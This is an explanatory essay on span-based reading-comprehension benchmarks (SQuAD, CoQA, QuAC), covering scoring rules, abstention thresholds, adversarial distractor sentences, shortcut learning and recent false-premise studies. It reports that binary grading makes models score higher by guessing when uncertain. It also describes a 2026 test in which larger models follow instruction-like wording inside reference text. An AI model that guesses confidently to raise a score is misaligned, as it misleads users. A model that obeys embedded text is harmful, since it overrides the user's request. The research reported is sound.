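A system that can only copy a span from the text can score higher by leaving out part of the answer. One CoQA question asks which visitors Jessica was expecting, and the reference answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh". In the story, Annie's name is in one sentence and the other two are in the next. The shortest span with all three names is 22 words long, includes a clause about how excited Jessica was, and gets an F1 of 0.32. It is also longer than DrQA can return. "Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh" leaves out Annie but gets 0.67, the highest score for any span from these two sentences.

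The same restriction applies when the information is in different documents. For a question that comes without a paragraph, DrQA fetches five Wikipedia articles, scores the spans in all of them together and returns the highest-scoring span. Someone who asks for the populations of two cities, each with its own article, will get at most one of the two figures.

The model can give a count only if the passage states it, and it can't add a qualification of its own. In the QuAC dialogue about Daffy Duck, the teacher's answer about the lisp describes the explanation as an "often-repeated" story only because Wikipedia's writers had put that phrase next to it. The Wikipedia section also reports that Mel Blanc, who voiced the duck, contradicted the story. A person explaining the matter freely would probably have said so at once, but the student learned of it only by asking another question.

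If a passage describes a correlation as strictly negative and someone asks when it is positive, a span model could answer "strictly negative". A person might take this as a correction, but the model would have no way to indicate that the question was mistaken, and the reply would score 0 on SQuAD 2.0. The model also can't ask "What would you like to know about it?" when someone types only the name of a record, because an article about the record is unlikely to contain that sentence.

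None of these limits depends on how well the model understands the passage. Replacing BERT with a better network would make the scores more accurate, but the model would still be choosing among the same spans. Reddy and colleagues saw an advantage in restricting answers to spans, since choosing a span is easier to learn than composing an answer from a large vocabulary. On CoQA's test set, an unmodified DrQA had an F1 of 52.6, while a model that wrote its own answers and could copy words from the passage reached 44.1.

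### How CoQA and QuAC loosened the format

CoQA's answerers could edit the text they had highlighted, but the researchers wanted them to stay close to the passage's vocabulary to limit the number of possible answers. DrQA has to be trained on spans, so the researchers used the span that overlapped most with each human answer. If any word of the answer did not appear in the story, the model was trained to reply "unknown" instead, as it was for about 17% of the training questions.

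Many of these were yes/no questions, so the researchers added the words "yes" and "no" to the end of every passage. The model still answered by selecting a span, but it could now select either word. This raised the model's test F1 from 52.6 to 65.4. On development questions with the answer "yes", F1 rose from 7.9 to 75.7.

The CoQA paper also tests a system in which DrQA selects the evidence and a second model rewrites it as an answer. Given the evidence "current affairs, politics, and culture" for a counting question, the second model wrote "three". On counting questions the combined system had an F1 of 24.8, compared with 8.8 for the version with the two extra words and 88.3 for people. On questions that offered a choice, such as whether Jenny was older or younger, it scored 46.4, compared with 0 for the simpler system. But its overall F1 was 65.1, slightly lower than the simpler system's,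 partly because it did worse on yes/no questions. Fewer than 2% of CoQA's answers involve counting, so better counting barely raises the overall score.

Later in 2018, Yatskar adapted a span model built for QuAC to CoQA. The model selected a span or answered "yes" or "no", and it scored 67.8, higher than either system. At the time, a developer who wanted a high score had little reason to let a model write its own answers, even on CoQA, which had introduced free-form ones.

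Like SQuAD, QuAC requires answers to be spans copied from the text. A system also has to predict the teacher's signals, including whether the student "should", "could" or "should not" follow up. Choi and colleagues knew that spans limit what an answer can express, but chose them because they make evaluation simpler and more reliable. In the dialogue about Gaelic Ireland, the student asks where Leinster is. The teacher can't write "in the east of Ireland", so replies with a phrase about an army that landed in Ireland and retook Leinster. The student has to infer the location from that.

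In both datasets, a system trained in this way chooses its output from the passage and a short list of labels. It can lead the conversation only by signalling that the student should follow up, and it cannot suggest what to ask. It also cannot object to a question or ask why the student wants the information.

### The no-answer score

SQuAD 2.0 requires models to abstain on some questions. BERT does this by treating "no answer" as a span that starts and ends on a special marker at the front of the input. The marker gets a start score and an end score like any word, and their sum is the no-answer score. The model answers only if the score of its best span exceeds the no-answer score by more than a set threshold.

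Suppose the question is what the 1937 whaling treaty was called, and the span "Bald Eagle Protection Act" scores 7 against a no-answer score of 6. With a threshold of 0 the model gives the wrong law, and with a threshold of 2 it abstains. The paragraph doesn't determine which threshold is right. The researchers used whichever gave the highest F1 on the development set, as Rajpurkar and colleagues had done with their systems. The 2018 paper found that this worked slightly better than taking the likelier option, possibly because unanswerable questions make up a third of the training data but half of the test. The threshold therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of questions and how it awards points, not on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

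On SQuAD 2.0, a system that always abstains earns an F1 of 48.9, so only a higher score is evidence that a system uses the passage. BERT scored 83.1, and people scored 89.5. When the 2018 systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their wrong answers exactly matched the plausible but incorrect phrases that crowdworkers had picked in advance, and the same was true of people's wrong answers.

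The scoring rule also determines when a model should guess. Suppose the paragraph contains an answer with probability 0.6, and the model's best span is right with probability 0.45. Answering scores 0.45 points on average. Abstaining scores a point only when there is no answer, so it averages 0.40. The model therefore scores higher by answering, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. Over 100 such questions, it would give 45 correct answers and 55 wrong ones, and 40 of the wrong ones would be to questions the paragraph can't answer. Abstaining every time would score 40 points and produce no false statements.

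Partial credit makes guessing slightly more attractive. In 15 of the 100 cases, the paragraph has an answer but the model picks the wrong span, which may still share some words with the reference. If those spans have an average F1 of 0.4, they add another 6 points. By contrast, if we ignore partial credit, deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would lower the expected total from answering to 39.5, making abstaining the better choice.

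More generally, a model raises its expected score by answering when its best span is more likely to be right than the question is to have no answer. If the model puts the chance that the paragraph has an answer at 90%, it should give its best guess even at 11% confidence. If it puts that chance below 50%, it should always abstain, since a span can't be right more often than an answer exists. In CoQA, where only about 1% of questions are unanswerable, almost any guess is worth making. In the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, a guess can never lower the score.

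### Right-or-wrong grading and the replies to it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) applies the same reasoning to today's language models and their hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

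"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' false statements to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text, but some facts, like most people's birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. The researchers prove that a model will produce false statements even if that text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit that it doesn't know, but developers also want high benchmark scores, and the researchers argue that most benchmarks reward guessing.

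Their proof covers what they call binary grading, where every reply gets 1 or 0 and every abstention gets 0. A guess has some chance of a point and an abstention has none, so a system maximizes its expected score by never abstaining, however uncertain it is. The original SQuAD fits this definition. SQuAD 2.0 does not, because an empty reply to an unanswerable question gets 1, which weakens the incentive to guess. SQuAD 2.0 was ahead of many later benchmarks in this respect. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones, including GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. Nine used binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for "I don't know".

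The proof shows which strategy is best, but not how much of actual models' guessing is caused by grading. Grading directly affected guessing in the 2018 systems, because researchers set the threshold for answering to maximize F1. In a chat assistant, the effect of grading depends on many training decisions, and the model might also guess because it is bad at judging what it knows.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks rather than adding new tests for hallucination. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t, such as 75%. A correct answer would get 1 point, "I don't know" would get 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at 75% and 9 at 90%. The expected score from answering is then above 0 exactly when the model's confidence is above t. At a threshold of 50%, a model with the 0.45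 chance from the earlier example would lose 0.10 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

The Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics and agrees that the proposal would reduce hallucinations, but argues that it would spoil the user's experience. This objection seems strongest for questions asked out of idle curiosity and weakest for questions about something like a drug dose. The proposal allows for both, since the required confidence can be different for each. OpenAI's own post on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, replies to a different worry, that hallucinations are inevitable. It says that they are not, because a model can abstain, although no model will ever be 100% accurate, since some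 questions have no answer.

Announcing a new scoring rule is unlikely, on its own, to stop models from guessing. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which covers 11 frontier models, gives 1 point for a correct answer and takes away 100 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, and their average scores fell below zero, especially on the hardest questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain did not help.

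Training a model on the rule may work better, but it has been difficult. Kalai and colleagues suggested that a single model could be best at every level of required confidence if the instruction stated that level. Researchers who trained a model with randomly chosen levels did not get this result, which they attributed to the noise of learning from so many levels at once. Others argued that one model lacks the capacity to suit every attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any level that a user puts in the prompt.

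Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would lack some of the abilities that the span format left out. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a right/wrong/"I don't know" scheme ignores other ways to signal doubt, such as hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. It also can't be used to judge a reply that depends on what the user meant. In their example, someone asks about phones with landlines in mind and gets an answer about cellphones. Asking which kind they meant may have been the best reply, but the scheme gives no points for that.

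### From answer spans to chat assistants

The language models behind today's assistants write their replies one token at a time, so they need no start or end scores. But SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC helped teach some of them to follow instructions. FLAN, a collection Google researchers described in 2021, contains dozens of existing datasets, including these three, rewritten as requests. A typical prompt gives a paragraph, a question and an instruction to answer it, and the target reply is the stored answer, such as "gravity". For SQuAD 2.0, some prompts include an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the paragraph has no answer.

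Training on such an example raises the probability that the model writes "gravity" and then stops. The model never sees an example that goes on to explain how gravity causes rain to fall, so it learns the limits of the answer span as a habit. A model trained on FLAN can generate any word and could write "three", name all of Jessica's guests or ask what the user meant, but SQuAD's examples never train it to add an explanation or ask a question.

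In 2022, OpenAI compared models trained on collections of public datasets, such as FLAN, with a model trained on replies people wrote and on their judgements of its output. On requests from OpenAI's customers, people much preferred this model's replies to those of a FLAN-trained model of the same size. OpenAI's researchers suggested that public datasets favor tasks a program can score, such as question answering, while customers mostly wanted other things. Because the comparison covered whole collections and different training methods, it can't show how much the short answers in SQuAD or CoQA contributed to the difference.

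An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a single dataset, although it used span models. Yatskar trained a model on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on QuAC, where it scored an F1 of 34.3, compared with 60.6 for a model trained on QuAC. Answer length is one likely reason, since SQuAD's answers average about 3 words and QuAC's about 15 tokens, though the questions also differ. After further training on QuAC, the first model's F1 rose to 62.6, slightly above the model trained only on QuAC. It had lost behavior that did not suit QuAC and kept some of the reading skill it had learned from SQuAD.

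Later training on people's preferences has probably also removed most of any habit of short answers that chat assistants picked up from these datasets. A typical reply from the travel site's assistant in 2026 was over a thousand characters long. Long replies score badly on SQuAD, where even a correct full-sentence answer gets a low F1. Anyone who wants a good SQuAD score from a modern assistant has to tell it to reply in as few words as possible.

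## Controlled tests of what models learn from these datasets

A high F1 score shows that a model often gives the same words as a human annotator, but not how it finds them. The model may follow what the paragraph means, or it may look for a name close to words that also appear in the question. Both methods lead to the same answer on most SQuAD questions. To tell them apart, researchers change one part of the input or the training data, keep the rest fixed, and measure how the score changes.

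### Adding a misleading sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), two Stanford researchers added a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. Here is one of the altered paragraphs, shortened and reworded except for the added sentence, which is in italics:

> Peyton Manning is the only quarterback to have taken two different teams to several Super Bowls and, at 39, the oldest to play in one. The record used to belong to John Elway, who was 38 when his Broncos won Super Bowl XXXIII. *Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.*

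The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF, a leading span model of the time, answered "John Elway" without the added last sentence and "Jeff Dean" with it. That sentence doesn't contradict the rest of the paragraph, because it is about a different man, a different number and a game that doesn't exist.

A program drafted these sentences. It first altered the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution. The program then took a false answer of the right type ("Central Park") from a fixed list and combined it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers corrected the grammar of each draft,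 and three others removed any version that was still ungrammatical or that answered the original question.

The researchers tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. For each question, they tried up to five approved sentences on a model and scored only the model's worst answer. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model scored above 47.

Counting the worst of five attempts would lower anyone's score, because people also make occasional mistakes. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on this test. A fairer comparison uses one approved sentence picked at random for each question. On that version, people scored 89.2, a drop of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a drop of almost 29. When one of the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence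 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that a model doesn't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Other results fit that explanation. BiDAF was more likely to keep its right answer when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. Of the questions where it kept its right answer, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those where it didn't. A program also searched for the ten-word strings of gibberish, made from common words and words in the question, that would most mislead a model. These strings cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7. Finding such a string takes many queries to the model, so an ordinary reader would never come across one, but many real documents contain two similar sentences about different people.

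Training BiDAF on altered paragraphs apparently taught it to skip the last sentence and avoid a few names. The retrained model scored 70.4 on the test, up from 34.8, and lost less than a point on ordinary questions. The researchers then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of false answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage", for example. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model 34.3.

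### Training on answers from the first sentence

That retrained model learned to use position in the paragraph as a cue. In *Look at the First Sentence* (2020), Ko, Lee and colleagues tested how readily span models learn such cues. From SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, they kept only the 28,263 whose answers are in the paragraph's first sentence. They trained three models on this subset, the newest being XLNet, a 2019 successor to BERT. They then tested the models on the ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence. As a control, they trained the same models on a random sample of equal size.

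| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| The 28,263 with answers in the first sentence | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same 28,263, with each paragraph's sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

Compared with full training, F1 fell by 48.5 points for BiDAF, 51.2 for BERT and 44.0 for XLNet. The smaller number of examples explains only a little of this, since BERT lost 3.6 points when trained on the random sample. BERT still scored 85.8 on development questions with answers in the first sentence, but only 12.1 on the rest. The models in the last row trained on the same questions and answers, but the answers were no longer always at the start. They recovered most of the lost performance, which shows that answer position caused the drop.

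Ko and colleagues also found a remedy that leaves the paragraphs intact. During training, they combined the model's probabilities with those of a simple rule that always favors the first sentence. The rule already accounts for the answer's position, so the model can reduce its training error only by learning what else marks the answer. They removed the rule for testing, and BERT's F1 rose from 37.5 to 81.6.

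This experiment shows what a span model will learn if nothing in the training data prevents it, but not that models trained on all of SQuAD have the same fault. BERT trained on the full dataset scored 88.7 on questions with answers in the first sentence and 88.6 on the others. SQuAD's answers are spread widely enough that a model can't do well by always looking in one place. Conversations in CoQA and QuAC tend to follow the order of the text, so a question's place in the conversation may hint at where its answer is. Ko and colleagues did not test either dataset.

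### Removing the passage or the question

A more drastic test is to remove the passage or the question entirely. If a model still scores well, the benchmark does not require it to read what is missing. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this with five datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, using the span model QANet for SQuAD. To remove the question, they paired each passage and answer with a random question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered among them the answers to all the questions about that passage, so the input contained the right answer but no text connecting it to the question.

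On SQuAD, QANet scored an F1 of 79.1 with the full input, 4.0 without the passage and 14.8 without the question. Removing the passage or the question did much less damage on some of the other datasets. For example, on the stricter of two versions of Who-did-What, where the system has to fill in a name missing from a news sentence, a model without that sentence got 52.2% right and one with the full input got 67.0%. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" and credited its answer format, which forces a model to consult the passage.

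In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 as usual and then deleted parts of the test questions. BERT scored 75.6 with whole questions and still scored 49.5 with no question at all.

| | Kaushik and Lipton | Sen and Saffari |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 |
| Model | QANet | BERT |
| F1 with the full input | 79.1 | 75.6 |
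| F1 without the passage | 4.0 | not tested |
| F1 without the question | 14.8 | 49.5 |
| F1 for always abstaining | 0 | 50.1 |

The last row accounts for nearly all of the difference. A model that always abstains would score zero on the original SQuAD but 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0's development set, where 5,945 of the 11,873 questions are unanswerable. That is slightly more than BERT scored without being given the questions.

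A rough calculation suggests that BERT abstained almost every time. The calculation assumes that BERT abstained equally often on answerable and unanswerable questions, since a model that can't see the question has little basis for judging whether an answer exists. It also assumes that BERT's guesses were as good as QANet's without the question, which had an average F1 of 14.8. To reach 49.5 overall, BERT would then have to abstain on nearly 99% of the questions, and its guesses would add only about a tenth of a point.

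BERT's scores on partial questions show the same effect. It scored 36.4 with the first half of each question and 22.8 with only the first word, but its score more than doubled when that word was removed too. Sen and Saffari attribute this mainly to greater success on unanswerable questions. The word "Who" alone probably led the model to look for a person, while an empty question led it to abstain. The SQuAD 2.0 result therefore isn't evidence that BERT could answer without reading the question, and it doesn't contradict Kaushik and Lipton's praise for SQuAD.

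### Shuffled sentences, added words and negation

Sen and Saffari also shuffled the sentences in each SQuAD 2.0 test paragraph. F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5, which they took as a sign that models don't need to understand how a paragraph fits together. But most SQuAD questions ask about a single sentence, so a person would probably do almost as well with the sentences out of order.

Sen and Saffari also replaced the correct answers to a growing share of the answerable training questions with random ones. With 90% of these answers wrong, the model still reached an F1 of 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 with correct training data. They concluded that some of the test questions must be trivially easy. But the model may also have learned from the correct examples that remained. SQuAD 2.0 has about 86,800 answerable training questions, so roughly 8,700 still had the right answer,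 and the random answers followed no consistent pattern.

Adding "really", "actually" or "definitely" to a question, which doesn't change its meaning, lowered a model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 75.6 to 69.5. The drop is fairly small, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on the exact wording of the questions.

Negation produced the clearest case of a false cue. The researchers turned questions like "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader" and counted how often models still gave the original answer. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so less than 3% of the time, while models trained on four other datasets did so between 48% and 94% of the time. The SQuAD 2.0 model may not have understood negation any better, because 85% of the questions containing "n't" in its training data and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. Crowdworkers often made questions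 unanswerable by adding a negative. A model could learn from this to abstain whenever it sees one of these words, even if the paragraph answers the question.

### Moving a model to another dataset

A model that has learned to read, and not just the patterns of one dataset, should also do reasonably well on a similar dataset. Yatskar, whose counts of question types appear earlier, tested this by training the same type of span model on each of the three datasets and evaluating it on all three development sets.

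| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on CoQA | Tested on QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 34.3 |
| CoQA | 38.1 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| QuAC | 25.4 | 29.1 | 60.6 |

On QuAC, the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 reached the human level on 18.0% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the model trained on QuAC. On SQuAD 2.0, the models trained on CoQA and QuAC scored well below 50.1, the score for always abstaining. This is probably partly because both datasets have far fewer unanswerable questions, which gave the models fewer examples of when to abstain.

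Training a model on one dataset and then on another sometimes improved its score on the second. Starting with CoQA raised the SQuAD 2.0 score from 70.5 to 72.5, and starting with SQuAD 2.0 raised the CoQA score from 67.6 to 69.2. Starting with QuAC lowered the SQuAD 2.0 score by a point.

Sen and Saffari did a similar experiment with BERT and five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, QuAC, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and NewsQA. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions, and the NewsQA questions came from people who had seen only the headline and summary of a CNN article.

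| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On each dataset, the model trained on it scored best. Sen and Saffari dropped the earlier turns of each QuAC dialogue to fit SQuAD's format. Most QuAC questions refer back to something, so the input often didn't show who "he" was. The model trained on QuAC scored 33.3 on it, whereas an earlier BERT model that received the dialogue history had scored 54.4. The other four models scored between 20.2 and 21.6, about what always abstaining would get.

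The SQuAD 2.0 column is also hard to interpret because models can score points by abstaining. A model that had never seen a SQuAD example could score 53.5, only 3.4 points above the score for always abstaining. Sen and Saffari suggest from this that SQuAD is an easier test than QuAC, but the totals don't show how many of the points came from right answers rather than abstentions. Their count of shared words is more convincing. When a question had many words in common with the passage, more models found the answer if there was one, but fewer recognized the question as unanswerable if there wasn't. This suggests that models used shared words as a sign that an answer existed, as Jia and Liang had found by adding a sentence to the passage.

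Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, avoided the problem by removing all unanswerable questions. Their BERT model, trained on the original SQuAD, scored 86.5 on that dataset, 56.2 on QuAC and 35.6 on TriviaQA. The QuAC score isn't comparable with Yatskar's 34.3, because the model and the set of questions were both different. But scores still dropped sharply between datasets, even though the model never had to abstain.

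Yogatama and colleagues also showed that one model could learn several of these tasks together. When they trained BERT on a random mixture of SQuAD, QuAC, TriviaQA and several other tasks, it scored 85.4 on SQuAD, 60.0 on QuAC and 72.5 on TriviaQA. When they trained it on SQuAD first and TriviaQA afterwards, its SQuAD score fell rapidly. A network of the same design trained only on SQuAD, without BERT's earlier training on large amounts of text, scored just 14.9 on SQuAD, so most of the skill behind a high SQuAD score came from outside SQuAD.

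### Keeping the questions and changing the text

SQuAD and QuAC differ in how people wrote the questions, how long the answers are and what role earlier turns play, so a model's lower score on QuAC does not show which difference caused it. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) changed only the source of the passages. They used SQuAD's original instructions and worker interface to build four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. The passages came from Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets.

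The new Wikipedia set tested whether teams, after years of submitting models to the same test set, had unintentionally tuned them to its questions. If they had, later models would have lost more points on the new questions than earlier models. Miller and colleagues found no sign of this, and the old and new scores differed by about 1.5 points on average. The high scores therefore did not depend on one set of questions.

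The models' average F1 fell on other kinds of text, by 3.8 points on news, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on product reviews. Members of the research team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their F1 fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The passages were therefore a little harder for people too, but that explains only a small part of the models' losses. Miller and colleagues tested three other explanations: the mix of answer types, the difference in wording between question and passage, and the kind of reasoning needed. None came close to explaining the losses; the mix of answer types, for example, predicted a loss of two or three points on Reddit, where models lost 14.

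Models that scored higher on SQuAD nevertheless tended to score higher on the new sets. The scores fell close to a straight line, with R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.99. On Amazon reviews, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points, so the better models lost less. An early BiDAF model dropped from 77.2 to 56.2, while a version of BERT dropped from 92.7 to 80.8. Miller and colleagues repeated Jia and Liang's test on the same collection and again found that better models on SQuAD tended to do better with the added sentence, though the link was looser, with an R² of 0.73.

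One exception was the XLNet entry at the top of the leaderboard, which lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on the news articles, far more than similar models, including another version of XLNet. Anyone who chose it for its rank would have had a worse system for news than the second-place entry.

This study is the best evidence that success on SQuAD carries over to anything else. Models that scored higher on SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs also did better on product reviews, which none of them had trained on. But every test set used crowdworkers' questions about short passages, with answers copied from the text. The study shows that SQuAD scores predict how well models do the same task on other text, but not that they predict how well models give advice, write or carry out other tasks.

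### Which weaknesses remain in models of 2025 and 2026

Newer systems largely avoid some of these problems. A chat assistant writes its reply, so it has no start and end scores that could learn to favor the first sentence. Ko and colleagues expected models that write their answers to have less position bias, but had not yet tested this. Developers also no longer need to train a separate model for each dataset. The mixed training that Yogatama and colleagues tried in 2019 is now normal on a much larger scale, and one instruction-tuned model can take questions in the style of SQuAD, CoQA or QuAC.

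Current models may have memorized some of the benchmarks' text, which makes the old tests harder to interpret. *LatestEval* (2023) measured how well language models could predict the text of several benchmarks. QuAC's text was about as predictable as Wikipedia text the models had probably trained on, and much more predictable than newly written Wikipedia pages, which suggests that the models had memorized it. SQuAD 2.0 showed the same effect to a lesser degree. If a current model answers a QuAC question without the passage, it may be recalling the answer, so the test would no longer show whether the benchmark requires reading.

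More recent models are still distracted, though by harder material than a stray sentence about Jeff Dean. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), researchers added misleading documents to the material that a language model used for medical questions. Its accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the added documents conflicted with the right answer, and to 24.6% when they were passages designed to mislead. Conflicting documents are a tougher test than Jia and Liang's, because a person who knew no medicine might not know which to believe either. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also make mistakes when irrelevant material surrounds the problem. Its researchers built a training set to correct this and used none of the test's sources in it, a precaution whose importance Jia and Liang's retrained model had shown.

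Better models may also be prone to a kind of distraction that could not have affected BiDAF, which followed no instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks for something to do with a reference text that contains wording resembling an instruction. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to treat that wording as part of the request. For example, a model asked to summarize an email that ends "please reply in one sentence" might write a one-sentence summary, although the request in the email was meant for somebody else.

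*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text can change a model's answers to individual questions while its overall accuracy stays steady, because some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. Jia and Liang's measure would detect a large drop in accuracy but not these offsetting changes.

Even strong models still have trouble with false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) asked models 350 open-ended questions about quantum computing and 350 that contained a mistake, such as the assumption that Shor's algorithm solves every problem in a large class of hard problems. To answer a question with a mistake correctly, a model had to point out the mistake.

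| Model | False premises corrected | Open-ended questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 64.9% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.7% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 71.1% |

The newer models corrected more mistakes than GPT-4.1, the oldest in the table, but the gap between the two columns did not shrink. Newer models have come out since. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found a similar pattern for questions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2% to 11% more accurate than non-reasoning models but still left 26% to 42% of false assumptions unchallenged, and their replies varied with how strongly the question stated the assumption.

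Results vary widely between models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model abstained on 30.9% of 110 questions with a false premise and made up answers to the rest. Comparable small models made up answers at rates at least 42 percentage points lower. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions, so it was not uniformly cautious or careless.

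The way researchers collect unanswerable questions matters here as much as it did for SQuAD 2.0. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared a set of purpose-written unanswerable questions with real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the purpose-written set, answerable and unanswerable questions could be separated almost perfectly, largely because they differed in subject and vocabulary, much as the word "never" marked unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. About a quarter of the Reddit questions rest on a false assumption, and the confidence of five models was barely better than chance at identifying which ones.

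Whether a model corrects a false claim may also depend on the kind of request it appears in. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies false claims in requests for a piece of work, such as an instruction to discuss the controversy over OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2019, four years before the real date. It reports that models correct facts less when the request is for a routine task. SQuAD 2.0 doesn't test this, because all of its false premises are in questions. Checking every premise can also make a model worse at answering ordinary questions if it checks badly, according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

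Researchers still use SQuAD 2.0 to study abstaining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses it as one of three datasets with ten instruction-tuned models. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), summarizing earlier tests, reports that modern models often answer confidently when they lack the evidence. It also improves on the older design by deleting one example from a solvable language puzzle to make an unsolvable one. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a model can't use a cue like "never" to tell which is unsolvable.

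The newer AbstentionBench combines SQuAD 2.0 with many other datasets. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), each dataset includes both answerable and unanswerable questions, so that a model can't do well by abstaining every time. Whether this works depends on the scoring. In that paper's sample of 8,220 prompts, 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 44.7% on a single average. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would reveal this strategy, but Sen and Saffari did not report them for their test without questions.

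### From the model's cues to the person's problem

Suppose a tenant gives an assistant her lease, which mentions a $900 deposit for the flat and a $150 deposit for a parking space, and asks how much deposit she will get back. A model that relies on shared words could easily pick the wrong one, and a test like Jia and Liang's would reveal that weakness before it cost her money. Someone choosing an assistant to read leases has good reason to avoid a model that fails such a test.

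A model that passes these tests would tell a tenant that her deposit is $900, but she might still lose the money. She may have to send the landlord a new address within two weeks of moving out and not know to ask about that. Researchers can alter the lease or the question to learn what the model's answer depends on, but they have already chosen the question and the correct answer. To find out whether the tenant gets her deposit back, someone would have to follow what she does after reading the reply.

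## Word-overlap scores compared with human judgement

A program scores answers to SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC by counting the words each one shares with an annotator's answer. The resulting F1 score, which balances precision and recall over those words, is a good measure of correctness only if people who read the answers would mostly agree with it. The "human performance" figure at the top of each leaderboard comes from scoring people's answers the same way.

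### What "human performance" stands for

The human score on these leaderboards measures how well annotators agree with each other. In the first SQuAD paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer recorded for each question against the others and got an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8 on the test set. Most mismatches arose because one annotator included an optional phrase that another left out. For instance, one marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Scored against each other, these answers get an F1 of 0.67 and an EM of 0, though a teacher would probably accept both.

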